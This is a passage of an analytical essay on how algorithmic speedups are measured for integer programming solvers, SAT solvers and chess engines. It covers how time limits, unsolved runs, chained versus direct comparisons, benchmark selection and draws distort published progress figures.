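Sometimes an old solver never finishes, however long it runs. In a small example from Bixby, the task is to maximize x + y + z, where z = 0, 2x + 2y ≤ 1, and x and y are integers of either sign. The LP solution has x + y = ½. If the solver forces x to an integer, y can take a fractional value that restores the ½, and if it then forces y to an integer, x can do the same. Plain branch-and-bound continues this way forever. A modern solver first divides the constraint by 2 to get x + y ≤ ½, then rounds the ½ down to 0 because x + y must be an integer, and is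 almost done. The speedup on this problem is therefore infinite, and no type of average can handle an infinite value.

Testers usually deal with unfinished runs by recording the time limit as the running time. Some add a penalty and record, say, ten times the limit. Koch and colleagues tried several combinations on MIPLIB 2017 to show how much the result depends on them:

| Time limit | Unsolved runs count as the limit | As 10 times the limit | As 100 times the limit |
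|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

All six numbers describe the same solvers and problems. The average speedup is a geometric mean, so if a share s of the old solver's runs did not finish, recording a time ten times as long for each of them multiplies the average by 10 to the power s. In the 24-hour row, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the speedup by about 4.9, so s is about 69%. (This is a little above 149 out of 240, perhaps because Koch and colleagues dropped problems too easy to time.) Raising the limit from 1 hour to 24 multiplies the recorded time of these runs by 24, which should multiply the speedup by 24 to the power 0.69, or 9.0. The published speedup rises from 37 to 335, a factor of 9.1, so almost all of the increase comes from recording longer times for runs that never finished.

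The 335 is still a better estimate than the 37 for this set of problems. Both are lower bounds on the true average, because the old solvers needed more than 24 hours on these problems and recording 24 hours understates their times. The penalised figures are not bounds, because nobody knows whether an unfinished run would have taken ten times the limit or a thousand times. A tester can raise even the unpenalised number as high as they like by adding problems that only the new solver can finish.

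Comparing solvers only on problems that both finish has the opposite fault. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, imagine a solver that checks only whether setting every variable to zero works. No other program is faster on the few problems it solves, so none can beat it on this measure.

A short time limit also makes a weak solver look better than it is. In a 2012 benchmark of 87 problems with a one-hour limit, the free solver GLPK solved three and the academic solver SCIP more than 50, yet GLPK was measured as only 4.3 times slower. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch call such a factor meaningless, because nearly all of GLPK's times are just the one-hour limit.

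Koch and colleagues therefore report two numbers: a 50-fold speedup on problems that both generations can solve, and the 62% of problems that only the new one can solve. They warn against dividing one day by 104 seconds to get an "830-fold speedup". Two numbers are harder to quote than one, and other writers shorten the result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), for example, says that 62% of problems went from over 24 hours to 104 seconds on average. This is accurate, but it encourages readers to calculate the 830-fold speedup.

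Faster computers alone solve few additional problems. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch ran a 1998 academic solver on a 1998 computer and on one about 30 times faster. The faster machine solved roughly the same set of problems in a thirtieth of the time. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems on which the old solvers needed between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine a few times slower or faster would hardly have changed which problems they could solve. Multiplying a 20-fold hardware speedup by a 50-fold algorithmic speedup to get 1,000 works for problems that the old solvers could already handle. It doesn't apply to the other 149, because faster hardware alone would not have solved them in any reasonable time.

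### Two speedups for the same versions of CPLEX

The largest disagreement in the field is over the algorithmic speedup between CPLEX 1.2 (1991) and CPLEX 11.0 (2007). Bixby puts it at a factor of 29,530. Andrea Lodi puts it at 67.9 in a 2010 survey whose results Koch and colleagues summarise. Both used a time limit of 30,000 seconds and report on a collection of 1,852 MILPs, so they probably worked from the same runs.

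Bixby got his number by running twelve successive versions of CPLEX on a bank of identical machines in late 2007. (The 2012 account gives 1,892 models, the 2017 slides 1,852.) For each pair of consecutive versions, he kept the models that at least one of the two had solved, counted the time limit as the solution time when a version failed, and took the geometric mean of the ratios of solution times. He then multiplied the eleven results together. The biggest step, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers systematically added about thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored.

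Lodi's figure compares the first and last versions directly, over 1,734 models. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of the 1,852 models (about 278), and CPLEX 11.0 solved 67.1% (about 1,243). Those counts add up to less than 1,734, so Lodi's average must include at least 200 models that neither version solved, and probably closer to 500. When both versions run out of time, the recorded ratio is 1, as though there had been no progress.

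A small invented example shows why the two methods disagree. Three versions of a solver attempt three problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| B | unsolved | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| C | unsolved | unsolved | 1 second |

The tester first compares version 1 with version 2. Neither solves C, so the tester excludes it. The speedup ratios are 1 for A and 100 for B, with a geometric mean of 10. From version 2 to version 3 the ratios are 1, 1 and 1,000, again with a geometric mean of 10. The chained speedup is 10 × 10 = 100. A direct comparison of version 1 with version 3 gives ratios of 1, 100 and 1,000, whose geometric mean is 46.

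The chained and direct speedups differ only because the chained method drops problems that neither version can solve yet, so the set changes from step to step. Over a fixed set of problems, the geometric means of the steps multiply to give the direct result. If the tester had kept C in the first comparison with a ratio of 1,000 to 1,000, that step would have been 4.6 instead of 10, and 4.6 × 10 is 46, the same as the direct speedup. If we add a problem D that no version solves, the direct speedup falls to 18 and the chained one stays at 100.

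Both results depend on the time limit. If the limit were 10,000 seconds and the unsolved runs still failed, the chained speedup would be 681 and the direct speedup would be 215, even though no solver had changed.

The same arithmetic accounts for the gap in the CPLEX figures. If at least one of two versions solves a share s of the models, counting the models neither solves at a ratio of 1 reduces that step's speedup from r to r^s. The share that CPLEX solved rose from 15.0% to 67.1%, with a midpoint of 41%, and Bixby's speedup of 29,530 raised to the power 0.41 is 68. The close match with Lodi's 67.9 is partly luck, since the steps were unequal and Bixby and Lodi used slightly different sets of models. But the calculation shows that dropping unsolved models is enough to explain a 435-fold disagreement.

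Neither number measures how much faster CPLEX became on a typical model. Lodi's is too low, because the old version would have needed longer than 30,000 seconds on most of the models it failed to solve, and because models that neither version solved count as no progress. Bixby rightly calls his result "projected", since it assumes that the gain at each step, measured on the models that could be solved at the time, carries over to all the others. With a limit of 30,000 seconds, a model could show a direct speedup of 29,530 only if CPLEX 1.2 ran out of time and CPLEX 11.0 finished in about a second, so an average that large could not have been observed in this test.

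### Which figure other writers use

Whether software improved faster than hardware depends on which figure is used. Over the sixteen years, a speedup of 29,530 is a doubling about every 13 months, and a speedup of 67.9 is a doubling about every 32 months. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would have become 256 times faster, far less than Bixby's figure and nearly four times Lodi's.

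Chained speedups are cited much more widely. The *MIPLIB 2010* paper gives a speedup of 55,000 up to CPLEX 12.2, again on 1,852 problems, and multiplies it by the hardware speedup to get about 100 million over twenty years. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites a software speedup of 780,000 from 1991 to 2015 and a total of 450 billion with hardware included. Taken literally, that total means a problem solved in one second in 2015 would have taken about 14,000 years in 1991.

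Hernandez and Brown report Bixby's series as a 2-fold speedup every 13 months over 21 years. They say it is based on the total time spent on all the problems, but Bixby describes it as chained ratios. His factor of 29,000, multiplied by the 16.2 he adds for later Gurobi versions, does give a doubling in speed about every 13 months. Hernandez and Brown expected the result to be sensitive to the time limit, but dropping unsolved models probably matters at least as much.

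By 2017 Bixby had extended the chain to a 1.3-million-fold speedup, or 1.8-fold a year. He asked his audience to choose between running current software on a 1991 machine and 1991 software on a current machine, and said that the current software would win by a factor of about 300. This implies that hardware had improved about 4,300-fold. If the software factor were closer to a direct measurement, the old software on the new machine could win, at least on the problems it can solve. Nobody has run this comparison for integer programming, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran one between old and new SAT solvers.

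## The age and source of test problems in SAT solving

A SAT solver determines whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for each variable meets every clause. Each clause requires at least one of several conditions to hold, such as "a is true or b is false". Engineers translate questions about circuit designs and plans into such formulas. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, but solvers do far better in practice. According to *Assessing Progress in SAT Solvers Through the Lens of Incremental SAT* (Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021), solvers of the early 1990s could handle a few hundred variables, while modern ones routinely handle a few million in many applications.

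SAT researchers usually count how many problems a solver finishes within a time limit, so unlike testers of integer programming solvers, they don't have to assign running times to unfinished runs. But the count depends on which problems are in the test set, and sets of different ages and origins produce different estimates of how much solvers have improved.

### From backtracking to clause learning

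Until the late 1990s, the leading solvers relied on backtracking. A backtracking solver guesses a value for one variable, sets any other variables whose values the clauses then force, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it undoes the latest guess and tries the opposite value.

Suppose a solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for twenty unrelated variables, and then guesses that b is true. Two clauses now force a third variable, c, to be both true and false. A backtracking solver changes b. But each time it later changes one of the twenty unrelated guesses, it may set b to true again and reach the same contradiction, up to about a million times (2²⁰). A clause-learning solver identifies that a and b together caused the contradiction, adds the clause "a is false or b is false" to the formula, and never tries that pair again. It can also jump back past the twenty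 unrelated guesses.

*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) dates the breakthrough to around 2000 and credits it with an improvement of orders of magnitude. Later solvers added many refinements, including preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search starts.

### Old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one

For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2003 and from 2016–2019 on two computers, one with a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and one with a 2.6-gigahertz Xeon bought in 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The extended version of the paper, from 2021, has these results:

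| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat | 2019 | 72 | 187 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | | 53 | 134 |
| At least one of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

The best old solver on the new computer and the best new solver on the old computer both solved 105 problems. The averages were also nearly equal, at 91 and 92. Together, the three old solvers on new hardware solved 134 different problems, while the three new solvers on old hardware solved 124. The researchers conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, though "about as much" would fit these numbers better.

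Software had a clearer lead over hardware in the first version of *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, from 2020. The best old solver on the new computer solved 93 problems, the best new solver on the old computer solved 106, and the best new solver on the new computer solved 195. The old solvers included Grasp (1996) and zChaff (2001), and the researchers had not checked whether the answers were right. Biere, Fleury and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" for this reason in *The SAT Museum* (2023). On one unsatisfiable formula, zChaff reported a solution within 0.1 seconds without making a guess. They argue that accounting for such errors would make the new solvers look much better. In the extended version, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider dropped Grasp and zChaff, but one of the replacements was Forklift, which was stronger than any of the original three old solvers, and software's lead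 disappeared. They also ran the new computer at a lower clock speed, which if anything should have hurt the old solvers' score.

The gain from software also depends on the computer. Replacing the best old solver with the best new one adds 62 solved problems on the 1999 machine (43 to 105) and 83 on the 2019 machine (105 to 188). The average gains differ more, at 51 and 96. As a ratio, however, the gain for the best solvers is smaller on the newer machine, 1.8-fold against 2.4-fold. For the pooled trios, the number of added problems is also smaller on the newer machine, 64 against 71, but there the new solvers together solved 198 of the 200 problems, which left almost no room for a larger gain.

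Hardware also helps some algorithms much more than others. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested solvers that Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods, all in the same style and without hardware-specific optimizations. His backtracking solver solved six problems on the 1999 computer and six on the 2019 one, while his clause-learning solver went from 30 to 98. If the work doubles with every added variable, a computer twenty times faster can handle only about four more variables in the same time, so it is not surprising that newer hardware did so little for plain backtracking.

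Some modern solvers seem to need modern computers to perform well. MapleSat won the main solver contest of 2019, yet on the old machine it solved 33 fewer problems than Glucose, a solver three years older. The researchers are not sure why, but they suspect that MapleSat's data structures and settings suit processors with large caches (fast memory next to the processor). If they had tested MapleSat as the only new solver, two decades of software progress would have looked much smaller on the old machine.

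### Choosing problems that an old computer can run

The oldest available collection, 241 problems from a 1992–1993 contest, was too easy, as Glucose solved almost all of them in under a second each. A later library of more than 50,000 problems took Glucose 0.36 seconds per problem on average and contained a high proportion of random and handcrafted formulas. The competitions of 2002–2019 had interesting problems, but the researchers judged some of the recent ones too large to run on the old hardware. They chose an existing set of 200 problems, which other researchers had sampled from 2009 and 2012 contests after grading the problems by difficulty. In a trial run, Glucose solved 189 of these, taking 86 seconds on average.

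This filtering made the experiment possible but also affected its result. No solver on the 1999 computer can solve a formula too big for that machine's memory, so leaving such formulas out helps the new solvers on the old machine. The 512-megabyte cap on both machines also helps them, because it leaves most of the new computer's 128 gigabytes unused. Raising the cap to 1 gigabyte made little difference for the solvers tested that way, but the largest problems had already been excluded. The near-tie therefore applies to medium-sized problems that were hard around 2010. A set with many recent industrial formulas would probably have favoured hardware, at least until the old solvers became too slow to finish any of them.

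Fichte, Hecher and Szeider mention that solver developers have also widely used these 200 problems for tuning, which could have helped the programs from 2016 and 2019 but not those from 2003.

The age of the problems also affects when progress appears to have happened. MiniSat, whose best-known version dates from 2008, solved 173 of the 200 on the new computer, 68 more than the best solver of 2003 and only 15 fewer than the best of 2016–2019. Progress on this set therefore appears to nearly stop in 2008. Kochemazov and colleagues tested the same MiniSat on 1,550 problems from the competitions of 2017–2020, with 5,000 seconds for each. It solved 603, while a solver with the techniques of 2020 solved 978. The newer software's lead over MiniSat is 9% on the older problems and 62% on the recent ones. The time limits differ, but a set on which a 2008 solver leaves only 27 problems unsolved can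 show very little later progress.

### Thirty years of competition winners

SAT solver developers disagree about how much solvers have improved since the early 2000s. Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, who created Grasp, have argued that there has been no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues set out to refute them. They collected 24 solvers, mostly competition winners from 1992 to 2022, and repaired the source code so that it would work with modern compilers, sometimes asking the original programmers to search their old computers. They ran every solver on the same type of 2016 processor with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The 2,000 test problems came from the competitions of 2002, 2011, 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and no two solvers contradicted each other on any of them.

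On all six test sets, newer solvers generally solved more problems than older ones. Most years brought small gains, with a jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers adopted preprocessing. The next appears in 2016 on the older sets but in 2019 on the 2021 and 2022 sets, so the choice of test set affects when progress seems to have sped up.

Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the regular competitions, had objected that the way organisers now choose problems may favour newer solvers, and that the 2011 set might not show the same progress. Biere and colleagues answer that it does, with the three winners of 2020–2022 ranking first and the solvers that won before 2005 ranking last. This is good evidence that recent selection methods did not create the trend, but it doesn't show how much they exaggerate it.

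The 2011 set has its own weakness because developers test new ideas on problems from past competitions, as Biere and colleagues acknowledge. The 2022 winner builds on the 2021 winner, which builds on the 2020 winner, and each team could practise on all the earlier sets. The 2022 winner beats the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems, but the museum's ranking puts the 2021 winner ahead on the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. The improvement from one year's winner to the next may therefore come partly from practice on earlier problems.

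Tuning solvers to familiar problems cannot explain the whole thirty-year trend. The 2022 problems were mostly new to every solver in the museum, and the 2011 problems predate the selection methods that Simon objected to. Newer solvers win on both sets. Without real progress, tuning would have to explain the 2011 result and selection the 2022 result, and the two would have to produce nearly the same ranking by coincidence. That seems unlikely for large differences, such as the one between solvers from 2003 and 2020, but quite possible for differences of a year or two.

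Biere and colleagues also admit, after a reviewer raised it, that they all have a stake in the competition as entrants or organisers and would like newer solvers to look better. Armin Biere himself wrote several of the winning programs. Their data and repaired solvers are public, so deliberate distortion would be easy to detect. Their use of only competition problems is harder to correct for, because the same community selected everything in the museum, mostly for itself.

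### Problems selected because MiniSat is slow on them

*SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers chose that year's 400 problems. Entrants and others submitted 1,260 new problems. The organisers removed every problem that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes, which left 1,012. From these they chose 300, limiting the number from any one author and roughly balancing satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, and they added 100 from earlier years. The purpose was to separate the best current solvers from one another, which easy problems would not do.

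The filter is reasonable for a contest but biases any comparison with MiniSat. The remaining problems include some on which MiniSat was slow only by chance, as with the integer programs that testers picked because old solvers were slow on them. The competition's limit is 5,000 seconds, so MiniSat can still solve some of these problems, which partly offsets the bias.

The 2020 filter removed about a fifth of the submissions. As a rough estimate of its effect, suppose that organisers had filtered all 1,550 problems of 2017–2020 in the same proportion, and that both solvers could finish every problem removed. Putting those problems back would add about 380 to each score, giving MiniSat 983 and the newer solver 1,358. The newer solver's lead would shrink from 62% to 38%. Neither percentage is the correct one, since there is no natural proportion of easy problems.

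The SAT Competition still uses MiniSat, an old solver, to screen submitted problems. Under the 2026 rules, each team in the main contest must submit 20 new problems, and at least ten of them must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This selects for problems that show progress over MiniSat. Every team also faces the other teams' problems, so the rule gives no team much of an advantage, but it tilts the whole set towards current solvers.

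Because the set of problems changes each year, the winners' scores cannot be compared directly. The 2020 winner solved 264 of 400 problems. The 2026 winner, which combined the solver Kissat with a program called satsuma, solved 276 (KIT, 2026). The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page had announced a set of between 300 and 600 problems for that year. The time limit was 5,000 seconds per problem in both years, but the two scores are almost no evidence of how much solvers improved over those six years. The set's composition also changed in between. In 2025, the SAT Competition used 184 newly submitted problems, 116 older submissions that no contest had used, and 100 problems from an earlier anniversary event.

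Small differences in these scores can also correspond to large differences in computation. In KIT's 2026 results for contests between solvers that use many processor cores, the winner on 32 cores solved 300 problems with 1,000 seconds for each, and the winner on 800 cores solved 301 with 200 seconds for each. If the problems were the same as in the main contest, as they were for the main and 32-core contests in 2020, then up to 32 times as much processor time led to only 25 more solved problems. Some of that time is wasted because cores duplicate each other's work. Still, a lead of a few per cent in problems solved may reflect a many-fold speedup, so it would be wrong to read MiniSat's 603 against 978 as a speedup of 1.6.

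The leading entrants have also become more alike in recent years. In 2020, for the first time in many years, the top four solvers came from four separate code bases. In 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat won every category of the main contest, and the runners-up descended from earlier Kissat versions. If most entrants start from the same program and test their changes on the same past problems, the competition can show steady gains that do not carry over to other uses.

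### Solvers inside other programs

Competition entrants solve each formula once, from scratch. Most practical software that uses a SAT solver calls it many times on slightly different formulas and keeps what the solver has learned between calls. Kochemazov and colleagues asked whether the progress seen in competitions helps in this setting. They modified a solver that came second in 2020 so they could switch its newer techniques on and off, which let one program stand in for the leading solvers of each year from 2016 to 2020. On the competition problems, these configurations performed about as well as the solvers they represented, or better.

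They then placed these versions, along with MiniSat and a 2013 version of Glucose, inside programs for two tasks. The first, MaxSAT, is to find the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible when no assignment satisfies them all, as when a timetable cannot meet every teacher's wishes. The second is to remove clauses from a contradictory formula until removing any one more would end the contradiction. Each problem had a time limit of one hour.

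| Task | MiniSat (2008) | Glucose (2013) | Techniques of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems, each solved once | 603 | 666 | 978 |
| MaxSAT, program RC2, first configuration | 779 | 790 | 741 |
| MaxSAT, program RC2, second configuration | 768 | 826 | 695 |
| MaxSAT, program LSU | 312 | 317 | 312 |
| Reducing contradictory formulas | 890 | 933 | 893 |

The solver with the techniques of 2020 is far ahead on competition problems but level with or behind MiniSat on all others. Switching off everything added after 2016 gave the best overall score, though it was barely better than Glucose's. Across these programs, performance improved modestly between 2008 and 2013 and hardly at all afterwards.

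Part of the explanation may be the kind of formula that recent competitions reward. Kochemazov and colleagues found that the 2020 runner-up solved 101 more satisfiable competition problems than the 2019 winner, but 17 fewer unsatisfiable ones. They attribute much of this to a local search component, which looks for a solution by changing a complete assignment step by step and so cannot show that no solution exists. RC2 mostly gives the solver unsatisfiable formulas, so local search helps it little. This can't be the full explanation, because LSU mostly gives the solver satisfiable formulas and the newest techniques did not help there either.

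The experiment has limits. Developers designed the newer techniques for single runs, and Kochemazov and colleagues restarted each technique's schedule at every call instead of adapting it to repeated use. They could not include Kissat, which won the 2020 competition, because it did not support repeated calls. One of the three researchers, Marques-Silva, had also said publicly that the field had seen no breakthrough, so neither side of this dispute is disinterested. But the test used established MaxSAT problems and programs that people run, and the results were unfavorable to the newer solvers even though the versions tested matched or beat the originals on the competition's problems.

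Biere and colleagues cite two further results that suggest the answer varies by application. Dutertre compared solvers from 2019 with MiniSat on formulas that come from reasoning about fixed-length binary numbers, as in checks of computer hardware and software. The newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but they ranked differently than in the competition, and the solver that had come second there finished seventh. Biere and two colleagues found that CaDiCaL, Biere's own solver, beats MiniSat by a wide margin at finding the variables that have the same value in every solution of a formula, a task that also takes repeated calls to the solver.

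## Converting chess strength into speed

Unlike a SAT solver, which either finishes a formula within the time limit or fails, a chess engine always produces a move, and extra time only makes the move better. Testers therefore judge engines by their scores against one another, which the Elo system turns into ratings. A player rated d points above its opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. Leads of 100, 200, and 400 points predict scores of 64%, 76%, and 91%.

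Only the difference between two chess ratings is meaningful, and only if the players have faced each other or common opponents. Pohl (2026), who runs a rating list for engines, calls his unit "Celo" (computer Elo) because engines are now so much stronger than people that they can't be given a realistic human rating.

A rating gain measures how often the new engine beats the old one, not how much computation it saves. To measure the savings, testers give the old engine more thinking time until the two score equally. The ratio of their times is the algorithmic speedup for reaching the new engine's strength.

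### What a doubling of thinking time is worth

A chess engine searches a tree of moves and replies. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function, then plays the move that leads to the best position if both sides play well. Each extra half-move of depth multiplies the number of positions to search. For Stockfish, a free engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade, the multiplier is about 1.8, according to a participant in the forum discussion *Multi-Threading at Root* (2025). Doubling the search time therefore adds slightly more than one half-move of depth. The deeper an engine already searches, the less often another half-move changes its choice, so later doublings tend to add fewer rating points.

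Michael Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured this by making Stockfish 8, from 2016, play against copies of itself that searched half as many positions, then half again, and so on:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
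| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The top rows are based on only about a hundred games each, too few to distinguish a gain of 14 points from zero, but the overall decline is far larger than the noise. The decline also varies by engine. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained more than 70 points per doubling until it was searching about 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 fell below 70 points at about 1 million.

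If doubling an engine's time is worth g points, an engine that is D points behind needs D/g doublings to draw level, so the speedup is 2 to the power D/g. Suppose an engine gains 300 points over its predecessor. If a doubling is worth 70 points, the predecessor needs 4.3 doublings, or about 20 times as much time, to catch up. If a doubling is worth 30 points, it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as much. The spread can be as wide within a single real engine. Stockfish 8 needed about 90 times as many positions per move to gain its last 300 points, reaching 3302, but less than twice as many to gain 300 points from 1903. Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power works out at 73 per doubling, but this is an average over decades of engines at very different points on the curve of strength against computing power.

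The Stockfish developers directly compared Stockfish 14 (July 2021) with Stockfish 17 (September 2024). *Useful data*, a page of the project's test results, gives the newer version's lead in rating points when the older one gets extra time. In the shorter games, each player starts with 10 seconds and gains 0.1 seconds per move. In the longer games, each player starts with 60 seconds and gains 0.6 seconds per move. An unbalanced opening gives one side an advantage from the start.

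| Time given to Stockfish 14 | Short games, unbalanced openings | Long games, unbalanced openings | Short games, balanced openings | Long games, balanced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 165 | 164 | 108 | 72 |
| 4 times as much | 42 | 88 | 11 | 19 |
| 6 times as much | 7 | 63 | −5 | 12 |
| 8 times as much | −18 | 46 | −15 | 7 |

With unbalanced openings and equal time, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 is almost exactly the same in short and long games, but the equivalent speedup is larger in long ones. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time to draw level in short games and, by the developers' estimate, 16 times as much in long ones. The second figure is an extrapolation, since they tested only up to 8 times. It is roughly consistent with their results, because Stockfish 14 was still 46 points behind at that level and had been gaining a steady 40 or so with each doubling.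 Over the 38 months between the two releases, a 6-fold speedup is a halving time of 15 months and a 16-fold speedup is one of less than 10. The Stockfish 17 release notes give the smaller figure, "at least 6 times faster".

A rule of thumb cannot capture this difference. The forum participant who estimated the multiplier of 1.8 also estimates that doubling the speed adds 50 to 80 points. At that rate, a 165-point lead equals a speedup of between 4 and 10, whatever the length of the game.

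Newer engines also gain less from extra time. In very fast games, 20% more time was worth 38 rating points to Stockfish 7 and 25 to Stockfish 15. Converting a rating gain into a speedup using a value measured on an older engine will therefore tend to understate the speedup.

Converting by search depth is even more misleading. Stockfish 10 needs 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49 from the opening position, but only about 21 times as many to reach depth 30. Newer versions reach a given depth partly by skipping more lines of play, so two versions at the same depth do not play equally well. Neither ratio therefore measures the speedup at equal playing strength.

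### Old engines on new machines and new engines on old ones

Paul Christiano designed the two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He suggested Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, as the old engine and a recent tournament-winning Stockfish as the new one. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment.

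Hippke had already run a similar experiment to the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he slowed Stockfish 8 until it played at 2850, the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips, while Stockfish 8 needed only the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Hippke estimated that better algorithms had cut the computation needed by two to three orders of magnitude. He found a smaller gain on still older machines, because no program can play well when it searches very few positions.

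The date depends on how one converts modern computation to old hardware. In 2020 Hippke used general ratings of processor speed. For the 2021 rerun he used the number of positions that Stockfish 8 searches per second on old processors, and with that change the year when a PC running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov became 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level in about 2006, so the better software was equivalent to roughly nine years of hardware progress. The comparison also places a human rating on an engine scale, which Pohl's separate unit is meant to discourage.

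The second match ran an old engine on new hardware. Early versions of Fritz could not communicate with modern testing software, so in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) Hippke used Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish. On the rating lists, Rebel on a 90-megahertz Pentium was 1,129 points behind. At that gap the Elo formula predicts about one draw in every 330 games, and Rebel should have done better than that on a modern machine. The result shows that the gap is enormous, but it can't be converted into a speedup, just as a speedup can't be calculated from an integer program that the old solver never finishes.

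Hippke then compared two engines that were close enough to compare, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older engine needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. A good desktop processor cost under $1,000 in both years, and the 2021 one searched about 8 times as many positions per second. Over those eight years, better algorithms halved the computation needed about every 19 months, while hardware doubled in speed about every 32 months. Hippke used only games of 30 seconds or less and expected longer ones to give the same answer, but the later tests of Stockfish 14 and 17 suggest that longer games would have given a larger speedup.

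Measuring progress in rating points gives a different split between hardware and algorithms. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from an eightfold increase in computation. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a list that tests many engines and 631 in the Stockfish project's tests of its versions against one another. Hippke divided the 189 points by each gap and concluded that hardware accounts for 30–50% of the progress and algorithms for 50–70%.

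This division probably overstates hardware's share. The project tests its versions with equal time, so the 631 points come from software alone, as do the 379 if the list's ratings are for equal hardware. Total progress over the eight years is then the software gap plus the 189 points from faster machines. Hardware's share falls to 23% (189 out of 820) or 33% (189 out of 568), and software's rises to 77% or 67%. That is close to the 70% Hippke guessed when he first replied to Christiano, and above the even split Grace reported for chess in 2013.

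For this purpose, the 379-point gap is more believable than the 631-point gap. Five doublings closed the whole gap, and the first three closed 189 points, an average of 63 each. If the gap were 379 points, the last two would have closed an average of 95 each, which is already high because returns should diminish. If it were 631, they would have closed an average of 221 each. Versions of one engine share most of their habits, and matches between them exaggerate small differences.

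A more recent test, Kovaci's *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre* (2026), used a much larger time ratio. Houdini 6, a leading engine from before the neural-network era, had 15 minutes per game, and Stockfish 18 had nine seconds. Stockfish still won by 65.5 to 34.5, so the speedup at that strength is more than 100-fold. This was a hobbyist's match of 100 games, and in a separate run Houdini was nearly level with Stockfish 17 after 12 games. Still, the result suggests that Christiano's second match would produce very large numbers.

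### Why draws shrink rating gains

With perfect play, chess is almost certainly a draw. Strong engines draw more often as they get more time, and draws pull both players' scores towards one half, which reduces the rating gap even when one player is clearly better. In a December 2025 forum post, *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Jouni reported 4,902 games between a development version of Stockfish and Stockfish 17, with 1,605 wins, 1,012 losses and 2,285 draws. This is a lead of 42 rating points, or 80 if draws are excluded.

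The balanced openings in the table of Stockfish 14 and 17 have the same effect on a larger scale. Testers play each opening twice, with the engines swapping sides. In the long games at equal time, the two versions tied in 62% of these pairs when the openings were balanced and in 15% when they were not. The measured lead was 72 points with balanced openings and 164 with unbalanced ones. At 70 points per doubling, these leads would imply a 2-fold and a 5-fold speedup, respectively.

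The time ratio is much steadier. In the short games, Stockfish 14 draws level when given about 5.3 times the time from balanced openings and about 6.5 times from unbalanced ones. The developers point out that the ratio at which two engines score equally does not depend on how ratings are defined. They also use a measure that compares only the pairs of games each engine won. In the long games, it gives 205 for balanced openings and 221 for unbalanced ones, instead of 72 and 164.

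Rating points and speedups can move in opposite directions as games get longer, because draws become more common. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 395 points between version 11 (January 2020) and version 18 (January 2026) at a short time control, 244 at a long one and 225 at a very long one. Yet the speedup between Stockfish 14 and 17 was largest in the slower games, because each extra doubling of thinking time helps the old engine less there. Rating gains don't always shrink in longer games. Stockfish 8 and 9 each gained slightly more points over the previous version in the longer games than in the short ones.

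Some engine developers expected draws to end measurable progress. A participant in *Doubling of time control* (2016) extrapolated from tests of the engine Komodo and estimated that, at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, doubling its thinking time would add no strength and every game it played against itself would be a draw. Ed Schröder, Rebel's author, recalls in Rebel's *time odds matches* that people in the 1990s wrongly predicted the same for engines that could search 14 half-moves deep.

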